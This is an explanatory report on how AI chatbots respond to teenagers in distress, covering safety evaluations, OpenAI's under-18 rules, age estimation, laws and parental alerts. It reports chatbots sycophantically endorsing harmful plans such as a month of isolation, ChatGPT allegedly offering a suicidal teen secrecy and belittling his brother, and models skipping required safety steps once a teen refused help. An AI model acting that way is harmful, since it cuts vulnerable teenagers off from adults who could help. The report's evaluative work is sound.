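Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning text produced before each reply, which gives some idea of why replies failed. In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified the risk but skipped or postponed a step that the criteria required, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. One example was "so chatbot won't push resources". The reply failed in 68% of these cases, compared with 14% of cases where the reasoning identified the risk and included every required step. The cases with complete plans may have been easier, and saved reasoning can leave out part of what produced a reply.

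In one published conversation, a 16-year-old has nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and is afraid to tell their therapist. Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the added instruction, begins well by suggesting words the teenager could use with the therapist and advising them to ask what would stay private. The teenager refuses, complaining that the chatbot is "just sending me away too". Claude apologises, and several messages later it states that the teenager probably has post-traumatic stress disorder, which a chatbot can't diagnose. It does not return to the question of telling the therapist, even though the teenager had said in their first message that they feared this would lead to another family meeting and more medication.

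Teen Mental Health First Aid has Dan decide beforehand that someone will be told, so he is prepared if Ben refuses. A chatbot with no such plan seems to have two poor options when a teenager refuses, repeating the suggestion or dropping it.

Chatbots also seem vulnerable to appeals to loyalty. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) describes *QH-Bench*, a Chinese-language test that includes 100 four-turn conversations. GLM-4-32B did best on these, but its replies still helped the user toward some risk in 60% of the conversations in which the user first built a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or confidentiality. InternLM2.5-20B did best on single messages.

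### General assistants and companion bots

Chatbots sold as companions have done worse than general assistants in peer-reviewed tests. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues tested ten general assistants and 15 companions in the first half of 2025 (*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, 2025). An investigator posed as a teenager in three situations: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot each one came from.

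The general assistants recognised the need for more help in 27 of 30 conversations and referred the teenager to a specific resource in 22. The companions recognised the need in only 18 of 45 conversations and gave a specific referral in 5. Brewster cautioned in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* that the study had not compared the chatbots with clinicians, so their overall quality is hard to judge. A paediatrician might have scored perfectly or might also have failed to mention a hotline.

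In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten bots to approve two plans for each teenager that any competent therapist would oppose. He pressed each bot for a clear answer. By the paper's count, the bots endorsed the plans in 19 of 60 cases, though its tables add up to 20. ChatGPT and Gemini, which Clark had asked to act as therapists, each endorsed one of the six plans.

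Nine of the ten bots approved of a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk to no human being, and several praised it as mature or brave. This plan is the most relevant to help-seeking because it would cut her off from everyone who might notice that she was getting worse. All ten bots opposed cocaine use, but a bot that does so can still miss the danger in a request that sounds like self-care.

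### Why the tests disagree

In 2025, every reply in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* encouraged the user to seek help. That year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with a fictional 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of such tests, 44% of the replies contained harmful content. Both results can be true because a reply can recommend a helpline and also contain something dangerous, and such a reply would pass a test that checks only for the helpline.

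Small changes in the story can also change whether a chatbot suggests telling an adult. In the first of those tests, one reply urged the pupil whose teacher wanted nude pictures to tell a trusted adult immediately. When Clark posed as a 14-year-old boy wondering whether to accept a date with a 24-year-old teacher, six of ten bots did not suggest telling an adult. Both children needed the same help, but the boy presented the abuse as an opportunity, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may treat it as one.

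#### The account and the route

Results also depend on what the chatbot knows about the user's age. In the November 2025 assessment, only ChatGPT took the teenager's age into account, while the other three replied that they didn't know it. Claude's terms required users to be adults, so it had no teen protections to test. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) measured the effect of age information using questions from children aged 7 to 11. Hints that a child was writing raised safety scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. The large effect of the age instruction in *SAFE-Teen* suggests that age information also matters for teenagers, although they write differently from young children.

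Some researchers use the app a teenager would open. Others send messages through an API, the connection software developers use, which may lack some of the app's protections. Cantor, Huang and colleagues compared the two in March 2026 for their paper *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They sent 30 questions about suicide 100 times by each route to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers did not pose as teenagers.

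The models directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in the apps. Across all the questions, however, Gemini answered slightly more often in its app than through the API. *SAFE-Teen* used APIs, so its failure rates may not match what teenagers see in the apps. They may be closer to what teenagers see in a game or homework tool that another company built on the same model.

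#### The pass mark

Scoring rules can make the same behaviour look much better or worse. *SAFE-Teen* counts a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails that criterion in any version of the scenario. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it makes the overall failure rate higher than the rate in an average conversation. In the matched conversations without the age instruction, the failure rate across all criteria was only 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager refused it.

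Common Sense Media requires chatbots to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, and a serious failure there can determine the whole product's rating. ChatGPT therefore failed with 88% for suicide and self-harm. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, general assistants gave referrals in 73% of conversations and looked good because companion chatbots did so much worse. A high threshold makes sense where a missed crisis could lead to a death, but it means a product can fail even when most of its replies are acceptable.

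Tests also measure different qualities. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* tracked chatbots' replies for a year as testers asked how to help a suicidal friend, with close attention to emotional tone. All but one chatbot leaned towards a positive tone. A warm tone might help someone worried about a friend keep reading, but they also need to know whom to go to for help.

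Experts don't agree on what a good reply is either. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health. Their agreement scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect and researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some raters were consistently stricter than others, so averaging more ratings would not remove the disagreement.

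The clinicians who worked on *SAFE-Teen* had similar trouble agreeing on how far a chatbot should probe for danger without raising worries the teenager didn't have. Three other psychiatrists might therefore have picked a different set of 201 messages for the ChatGPT test. That would affect the before-and-after comparison less than the overall score, because both rounds used the same messages and the same list.

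### Tests by the companies themselves

OpenAI has committed to include evaluations for users under 18 in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and Common Sense Media gives it credit for this. A company can test a model with all the finished product's protections in place before any teenager uses it, and can repeat the test whenever something changes. The company also chooses the test messages and the pass mark, so outsiders need to see both to judge the result.

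OpenAI's greatest advantage is that it knows what teenagers actually write. Outside researchers have to work without that knowledge, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) shows. Its trial test of replies to American adolescents weights each kind of failure by how serious the problem is, how common it is among teenagers and how many of them probably use each chatbot. A rare failure in a very popular product can then count for more than a frequent one in a product few teenagers use. The method is sensible, but the researchers had to assume how often teenagers ask for such advice, which OpenAI could calculate from its own records.

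OpenAI has not published safety data on individual features for the August launch. It says hotline displays increased, but that can't settle the dispute over referrals without the number of conversations in which a hotline was warranted. If OpenAI published the weekly share of those conversations that included one from July to September, outsiders could see whether the fall in referrals that the testers found also occurred in real teenagers' conversations.

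## Rules for under-18 users and how age is estimated

In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed much less often when the researchers told them that the user was a teenager and added a few instructions. A teenager using a real product gets that benefit only if the company has written sensible rules for minors and can work out that she is under 18.

### OpenAI's Under-18 Principles

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, after previewing them with the American Psychological Association and other outside experts. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

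- put teenagers' safety first, even if other goals suffer
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults
- be open with them about what to expect

The company also calls for extra care with self-harm and suicide, romantic or sexualised roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities and drugs, body image and disordered eating, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. If the danger is immediate, ChatGPT should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

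Extra care for under-18 users doesn't mean refusing to discuss sex or suicide, but a teenager could easily get that impression from the news. *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) described content restrictions on both subjects. A teenager who thinks ChatGPT won't discuss suicide may never mention it.

OpenAI revised the principles in August 2026, mainly to make ChatGPT behave less like a person. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should avoid romantic language, do nothing to make a teenager emotionally dependent on it, and never present itself as conscious or able to feel.

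Research on help-seeking supports some of these rules much better than others:

| Rule | Support from research on help-seeking |
|---|---|
| Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help | Strong evidence of need, because many suicidal teenagers have told no adult; weak evidence that a chatbot's encouragement changes this |
| Don't help a minor hide danger from a trusted caregiver | Moderate; school programs teach friends to refuse secrecy, but the trials didn't test that advice separately |
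| Be open about what to expect | Fairly strong, if the teenager learns who else might find out |
| Put safety first | Mixed; it depends on whether the rule keeps teenagers willing to talk |
| Treat teenagers as teenagers | Little direct evidence |
| Don't claim feelings or act like a friend | Little; the main grounds are honesty and concern about dependence |
| No romantic, sexual or violent roleplay | None; the ground is child protection |

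CDO Magazine reports that the December text told models to put safety above autonomy when there is a risk of harm. But taking all control away from a suicidal teenager can make her less safe, because she may not tell anyone she is in danger. In the study by Lothen-Kline and colleagues, far fewer young people reported suicidal thoughts once the researchers had warned that they would tell parents. Letting a teenager choose which adult to tell respects her autonomy and may also be safer.

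#### Hiding danger from a caregiver

The rule on secrecy comes closest to what students learn in teen Mental Health First Aid. As Common Sense Media describes the August text, ChatGPT should not help a minor hide symptoms or communications from a trusted caregiver. If a girl asks how to keep her mother from noticing that she has stopped eating, ChatGPT should decline. ChatGPT's alleged offer to Adam Raine to "keep it just here, just us" would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

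Not every parent is a trusted caregiver. Suppose a boy's father hits him, and the boy asks how to see the school nurse without his father finding out. He is hiding something from a parent, but he is also seeking help. An assistant that treated every parent as a trusted caregiver would refuse him. Fazel and colleagues found that students who feel unsafe at home are among those most likely to avoid help for fear that their parents will find out. An assistant should ask why a teenager doesn't want a parent to know before deciding whether the request is dangerous.

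The rule also requires less of ChatGPT than the course does of Dan, who refuses to keep Ben's secret and then makes sure that an adult finds out. ChatGPT could obey the rule just by declining to help a teenager hide something. Many teenagers in danger don't tell anyone and never ask for help hiding anything, so the commitment to encourage offline support matters more for them.

#### Limits on acting like a friend

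OpenAI's head of child development, Allison Mishkin, told Ortutay that her team had looked for the "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. The cues are hypothetical because the surveys of help-seeking don't show that a teenager who hears a chatbot's favourite colour becomes less likely to talk to her sister. Other reasons for the rule are that a model that claims to have feelings may mislead a thirteen-year-old, and that a teenager who depends on it could lose practice at friendships.

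The written rule is somewhat softer than OpenAI's public summary of it. In The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, says the model "shouldn't call itself a friend". The passage Common Sense Media quotes from the principles says only that the model should "take extra care not to initiate relational framing". That leaves unclear what the model should do when a teenager calls it a friend first, which is probably more common.

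Teenagers can also choose a "friendly" style for ChatGPT and turn up its warmth and enthusiasm, as Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Torney and Radesky suspect that a warm voice could affect a teenager emotionally regardless of how ChatGPT describes itself.

The lines that most harm help-seeking are probably those that set the chatbot against other people. The Raine complaint quotes ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. ChatGPT could have written that without claiming any feelings or calling itself a friend. A rule against belittling a teenager's relatives and friends would have stronger support than a ban on chatbots naming a favourite colour.

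### What other companies do

OpenAI puts teenagers in a restricted mode of ChatGPT. Ortutay compares this to Meta's teen accounts on Instagram, which have stricter settings than adult accounts. ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, but Common Sense Media found that the sign-up process does not check for it.

Anthropic excludes minors from its Claude app. In December 2025 it said that it would disable accounts it confirmed belonged to minors, and that its software looked for users who gave their age in conversation. Exclusion spares the company from designing for teenagers, but some will use the app anyway. A sixteen-year-old who mentions her age while describing suicidal thoughts could then lose access to the assistant she is confiding in. A company with this policy needs to make sure that she has a hotline number, and preferably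 a person to contact, before it closes her account. Age rules alone don't determine how well a model responds, since Claude was better than the other assistants at connecting scattered warning signs in the November 2025 tests.

Google lets teenagers use Gemini under tighter content rules, and in 2025 it began letting children under 13 use it through accounts managed by their parents. It also supplies Gemini to schools, which may decide whether a pupil has access. The North Carolina lawsuit arose in that school setting.

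The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* reported in October 2025 that Meta, like OpenAI, had changed how its chatbots respond to teenagers who ask about suicide or show signs of distress. Meta chose to stop its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teenagers, and to have them direct teenagers to expert resources. In January 2026 it also suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, though they could still use its general assistant.

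Blocking the subject prevents the worst replies, but it also resembles the refusals that one teenager in the Ramirez interviews complained about. A teenager who has just put the problem into words may take a refusal as a sign that she shouldn't have mentioned it.

Character.AI changed its product for minors the most. In November 2025 it ended open-ended chat for users under 18 and offered them more structured activities, such as interactive stories. There was a good case for this, given how badly companion bots did in the tests by Brewster and colleagues. But some of those teenagers had presumably been confiding in a character every night, and it would be useful to know whether they then told a person, moved to another chatbot or told nobody.

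Many teenagers also use these models through other companies' products. In March 2026 OpenAI published safety policies that outside developers can use to filter content for teenagers. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six subjects in the first release: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. None is specifically about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point, but a small company that adopted them for a homework app might wrongly assume they cover the most serious risk.

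### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

A user gives an age when opening a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI does not routinely check it. Instead, software estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about.

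If the software later flags an adult account as possibly belonging to a minor, the account stays open but switches to ChatGPT for Teens, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would also apply the teen settings when it was unsure of someone's age or had too little information.

An adult wrongly identified as under 18 can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. In Italy, it may ask for both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once someone verifies their age, OpenAI stops running the prediction on that account.

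#### Two kinds of mistake

The software can classify a teenager as an adult or an adult as a teenager, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. OpenAI had published no accuracy figures by the August launch, according to The Next Web, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts registered to adults really belong to teenagers. If the software catches 80 of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it will miss 20 teenagers and flag 45 adults. A more cautious setting might miss only five teenagers but wrongly flag 15% of the adults. It would then flag 135 adults, more than the 95 teenagers it caught.

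Treating a teenager in distress as an adult is a more serious mistake than the reverse, because she loses the teen rules and any link to a parent's account ends. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that the teenager and the linked parent both get a warning about a week beforehand. If the software is wrong, though, only the teenager can verify her age, and a girl who doesn't want her parents to receive alerts has little reason to do so.

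An adult treated as a teenager loses access to some content and features until they prove their age. This is less harmful than treating a teenager as an adult, so it makes sense to apply the teen settings in doubtful cases. But a man who uses ChatGPT to talk about his depression may not want to send his face or passport to a company he has never heard of, even if it promises to delete the image. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could ask to see your ID* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

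OpenAI also has a financial reason not to flag too many adults as teenagers. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that adults on its free and cheapest paid plans may see advertisements, while teenagers currently see none, so OpenAI cannot advertise to adults placed in the teen mode. There is no evidence that this incentive has influenced the software, but it is another reason to publish both error rates.

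#### The test with 19-year-olds' accounts

Common Sense Media tested the prediction software on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 different messages in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, school lockers, summer camp, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them places. Some messages stated that the user was 13.

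ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to the teen mode. It acknowledged in its replies that the user was a minor, and even correctly gave the age as 13, but the testers saw no extra safeguards and no request to verify that age. Common Sense Media worries that a parent who reads such a reply will assume the teen protections are on.

A test of a few accounts can't show how many teenagers the software misses overall. OpenAI disputed the result, and a week may have been too short for a fair test, since two of the software's signals are the age of the account and patterns of use over time. But OpenAI has incomplete information about an account with only a week's history, and it had said it would treat such users as minors.

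The statement "I'm 13" is stronger evidence that a user is a minor. Some adults will type it as a joke or while helping a child with homework, which is a reason not to reclassify an account permanently because of one sentence. But ChatGPT could follow the teen rules for the rest of that conversation while the slower system gathers evidence. If the user is an adult, the mistake would make that one conversation unusually cautious.

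Torney and Radesky also ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in. The software then has almost no history to estimate age from, so its ordinary replies also have to be safe for a fifteen-year-old.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was among the first American state laws on chatbots. It applies to companion chatbots, but the definition is broad, and CalMatters (2025) gives ChatGPT as an example. Companies must monitor conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and take steps to prevent users from harming themselves, such as referring them to outside help. These requirements cover users of every age, so a teenager whom the software misclassifies as an adult should still get a crisis referral.

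Other duties apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor. According to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, an American privacy organisation, the company must then tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them of this every three hours and suggest a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit content. A company that makes no effort to learn its users' ages may therefore have fewer duties than one that does. People can sue over violations.

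Starting in July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they have made. Like OpenAI's figures on hotline displays, that number will mean little unless the state also knows how many conversations warranted a referral. The law doesn't require companies to notify parents.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Companies could not easily rule out such conduct, because a chatbot writes a new reply each time. In his veto message, published by the California Legislature, Newsom supported safeguards for minors but objected to "such broad restrictions" on conversational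 AI. He promised to work on another law.

In September 2026 he signed more bills on children's internet use, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). A time limit might interrupt a teenager who goes over the same quarrel every night, which researchers would call co-rumination. It could also cut off a girl just after she has typed that she wants to die. Companies should make sure a session never ends at that point without giving her someone to contact.

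American federal law mostly concerns younger children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal information from a child under 13, which helps explain why so many services set their minimum age at 13. That age has no particular connection to when a child can cope with a chatbot's reply about suicide. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several AI companies and the risks to children who use chatbots as companions, but an inquiry doesn't itself create new duties.

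Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to protect children from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share their output with other users. A private conversation with a chatbot that did neither seemed to fall outside that description. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 address companion chatbots directly and require age checks where a service could expose children to sexual material or material that encourages self-harm.

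The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it requires chatbot makers to tell users they are dealing with AI. The EU's data protection law lets each country choose the age, between 13 and 16, at which a child can consent to the use of their data online, so a fourteen-year-old may need a parent's consent in some countries but not others.

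These British, Australian and European rules deal mainly with what a child might see or be led to do, and much less with how an adult should find out that a child is in danger.

### Thirteen and seventeen

Common Sense Media detected no difference in ChatGPT's language, the complexity of its replies or the subjects it would discuss between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and those registered to 17-year-olds. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, had encouraged AI developers to "take a more protective approach for younger users" in a statement that OpenAI published with the December principles.

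In many places, the law on consent to care treats a thirteen-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. In England, doctors presume that patients of 16 and 17 can consent to treatment, while a younger patient can consent only if a professional judges that they understand the treatment well enough. California lets children of 12 and over consent to outpatient counselling if the professional considers them mature enough, though the professional normally has to try to involve a parent. Westside Health's *Unaccompanied Minor Behavioral Health Visits* describes an American clinic where patients aged 14 to 17 can attend counselling appointments without a parent's presence or consent. A thirteen-year-old can't go there alone. If an assistant tells both teenagers to "see a counsellor", the younger one may need an adult's help to follow that advice.

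The surveys offer less support for a sharp distinction. In the study by Palmer and colleagues, secondary pupils were much more likely than younger children to say they would hold back if their parents could see their answers. The wish for privacy from parents therefore seems well established in secondary school, but this comparison can't show how much it grows between 13 and 17. Hasking and colleagues found no difference by age in whether students had disclosed self-injury. Younger teenagers may be just as afraid of a parent's reaction as older ones are.

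On this evidence, companies should apply the same rules about immediate danger to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, but vary the practical help. With the 13-year-old, the assistant should use shorter words and focus on finding an adult who can make an appointment. With the 17-year-old, it could explain which services she can use without a parent, and still ask whether she would like a parent to know. The assistant would have to rely on the age the user gives, because OpenAI's software only estimates whether someone is under 18. Telling 13 from 17 by the times of day a person is active would be much harder.

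When a user turns 18, the teen protections switch off by default, and the link to a parent ends, along with any alerts. A student who has written about suicide for months at 17 is in no less danger the day she turns 18. OpenAI lets adults turn the filter for sensitive content back on, accept a new link to a parent, or name a "Trusted Contact" for extra support. The notice it sends a week before the change would be a good place to ask her to choose one.

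## Parental alerts and other ways to bring in an adult

Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl tells an AI assistant late at night that she has some pills and is thinking of taking them. The assistant could persuade her to wake her mother. She could ring a hotline, where a counsellor would take over. Or the company that runs the assistant could act without her, by messaging her parents or school or by asking emergency services to go to her home.

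A teenager who goes to her mother or calls a hotline chooses who knows and what they hear, but she can also close the app and do neither. The company running the assistant can contact someone without her cooperation, but it needs that person's contact details and can judge her situation only from what she has typed.

The adults she might reach at midnight can help in different ways. The hotline counsellor is awake and trained but can't take the pills away. Her mother can, if she sees the message on her phone. A school counsellor may know the girl well but not hear about it until morning. An ambulance crew can treat her if she has already taken the pills and someone gives them the address. But if she was only thinking aloud, a crew at the door would be a frightening way for her family to find out.

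### How OpenAI's alert works

OpenAI launched parental alerts in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms but argued that alerting a parent was still better than staying silent.

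None of this happens unless the teenager has a linked account. Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* gives the current rules. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. Alerts are on by default. Either side can end the link at any time, but the parent gets a notice if the teenager does. Reviewers now look for possible eating disorders as well as serious self-harm concerns. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents when it bans a linked account for violent activity. It does not intend this rule to cover fiction, gaming or general anger.

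The brief message describes the type of concern and may suggest sources of support, but it includes nothing the teenager wrote. In one alert that Common Sense Media received during its tests, OpenAI reported that it had "recently detected a prompt from your child" that might relate to suicide or self-harm. The alert didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the child had written the prompt ten minutes earlier or the previous afternoon.

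It makes sense to leave the transcript out of the alert, because a parent who knows only that the concern is self-harm has to ask about it, and a girl whose diary-like messages stay private has less reason to regret typing them. But including the time of the conversation would reveal almost nothing private and would help the parent decide whether to wake her.

Alerts are now supposed to arrive faster. When ChatGPT's parental controls launched, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that parents should expect a message hours after the software flagged a conversation. By October 2026, OpenAI had committed to sending alerts in less than an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

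An hour could still be too long for the girl with the pills. OpenAI warns parents that alerts are not real-time monitoring and tells them to call emergency services if they think their child is in immediate danger. At the 2025 launch, the company said it was still working out when to contact them itself, for example if a teenager's life was at risk and it could not reach a parent.

### Meta's alerts and topic lists

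Meta followed in July 2026 with alerts about teenagers' conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a similar process in which software flags a conversation and a person reviews it before any alert goes out. The alerts go only to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. They started in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. They extend an earlier system, reported in February, that alerts supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for terms about suicide or self-harm (Ortutay, 2026).

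The two companies treat doubtful cases differently. OpenAI's reviewers look for a serious concern, while Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta acknowledges that this will sometimes worry parents without cause.

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get an alert | One linked parent or guardian | Parents who supervise the teenager's account |
| What can trigger it | Serious self-harm concern, possible eating disorder, or a ban for violent activity | Possible suicide or self-harm |
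| Human review | For self-harm and eating concerns | For every flagged chat |
| What else parents can see | The teenager's settings | Topics of the past week's chats |

The topic lists that Meta shows parents cover much more than signs of danger. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that a supervising parent can open a heading such as "Health and Wellbeing" and see whether the past week's chats included mental health. The list includes topics that Meta AI declined to discuss, so a boy who asks about panic attacks and gets no answer may still have to explain to his father why he asked.

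Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with its assistant suggests that someone is about to attempt suicide. It already does this when it learns of a Facebook or Instagram post that suggests a credible risk of suicide, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. That figure shows a large company can run such a system, but we can't tell from it how many of those people were in danger or what happened after responders arrived.

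### Trying to trigger an alert

Common Sense Media tested how much a teenager has to write before ChatGPT alerts a parent. Its testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. They posed as four girls: Amara, 14, who wanted to die; Priya, 13, who cut herself; and Vivian, 17, and Elise, 16, who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. One tester wrote, "I just need to make a plan to end it". No alert arrived, either within the hour or later.

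The organisation did receive four alerts in its wider testing, which ran for weeks. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 990 messages from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of these warranted a crisis resource. Two alerts came, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, testers sent 450 messages from another such account, of which 251 warranted a crisis resource. Two alerts came again, but each arrived within an hour of testing on its subject.

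The failure to repeat the alerts is a more serious problem than their number, which was two for 251 serious messages. A parent doesn't need an alert for every such message, and many messages that warrant a hotline number don't warrant telling a parent. But neither alert was repeated while the conversations about suicide and eating continued, so a parent who overlooked the email would have received no other.

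#### The three-hour rule

OpenAI told Common Sense Media before publication that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can reach a parent. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that most of the tests may have finished before the three hours were up, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI told Tech Times UK that the delay comes from identity checks on the adult, which are meant to avoid linking a teenager to "the wrong parent — or even worse, a bad actor".

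The objection is partly fair, because a conversation that takes place within an hour of linking can't test a system that needs three hours to start. But Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for longer than three hours. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes on behalf of the testing team that alerts failed "well beyond that window". Neither source gives the number of conversations that took place after the wait, which would do the most to settle the dispute.

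Timing could also explain some of the missing alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI announced these alerts on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September, so testers who played Vivian or Elise before then could not have triggered one. In that case the software did not fail, but OpenAI still left parents three weeks in which they could reasonably have believed the alerts were working.

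#### Does a long history matter?

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single message is. If so, this is a bad design, because a girl who has used the assistant only for algebra might disclose a crisis once and never mention it again. Geo News reports OpenAI's figure that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, so even an hour of talk about suicide is more than four days' typical use.

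But the tests don't establish that history is the reason. The accounts that produced alerts had been linked for weeks and were on a paid plan, while those that didn't were new and free. Any of these differences could matter. An alert can also fail because the software misses the conversation or because a reviewer decides not to send anything. A better test would use an account that a parent linked months ago and that contains only homework. Testers could then send one explicit disclosure and wait for an alert.

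Some AI mental health apps made for teenagers have responded faster. In Common Sense Media's tests, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Common Sense Media doesn't name the apps in its assessment, and they probably serve far fewer teenagers than ChatGPT does. It accepts that a larger, global product may need a different method. Even at that scale, though, a call can wake a parent who would sleep through an email, and the caller can answer questions.

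### False alarms: an illustrative calculation

A fast alert is useful only if alerts are right often enough for parents to take them seriously. How often they are right depends on how rare the danger is and how accurate the software is.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000,000 teenagers use an assistant and 2,000 of them are in danger during a given month. Suppose also that the software detects 80% of those in danger (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.5% of the others (its specificity). It will flag 1,600 teenagers who are in danger, miss 400, and wrongly flag 4,990 of the other 998,000. If every flag led to an alert, about three in four alerts would be false, even though the software had classified more than 99% of the teenagers correctly.

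Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alerts to 998. In practice, stricter software would usually miss more teenagers in danger too.

Human reviewers can reduce the number of false alerts. If they dismissed 90% of the false flags and mistakenly dismissed 5% of the true ones, parents would get 1,520 true alerts and 499 false ones, so about three in four would be right. But the reviewers would have to read 6,590 cases a month, which at ten minutes each is about 1,100 hours of work. Much of that work would be at night if teenagers confide late in the day, and each case would have to be reviewed within an hour of the flag if the company met the standard OpenAI has promised.

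A false alarm can still help. A father who asks about a song lyric his daughter typed may learn that she is being bullied. Or he may take her phone away, and she may never write anything honest on it again. Under its rule for ambiguous cases, Meta accepts more false alarms so that it misses fewer teenagers who need help. That could be the right choice, but judging it would require Meta to follow up with families and count both kinds of mistake.

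### What parents and experts want to know

Adults don't agree on what deserves an alert. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 Americans: eight parents and 18 people with training or work experience in developmental psychology. Participants read excerpts from conversations with Character.AI characters donated by young people aged 13 to 21, then said what worried them and what they would want done about it.

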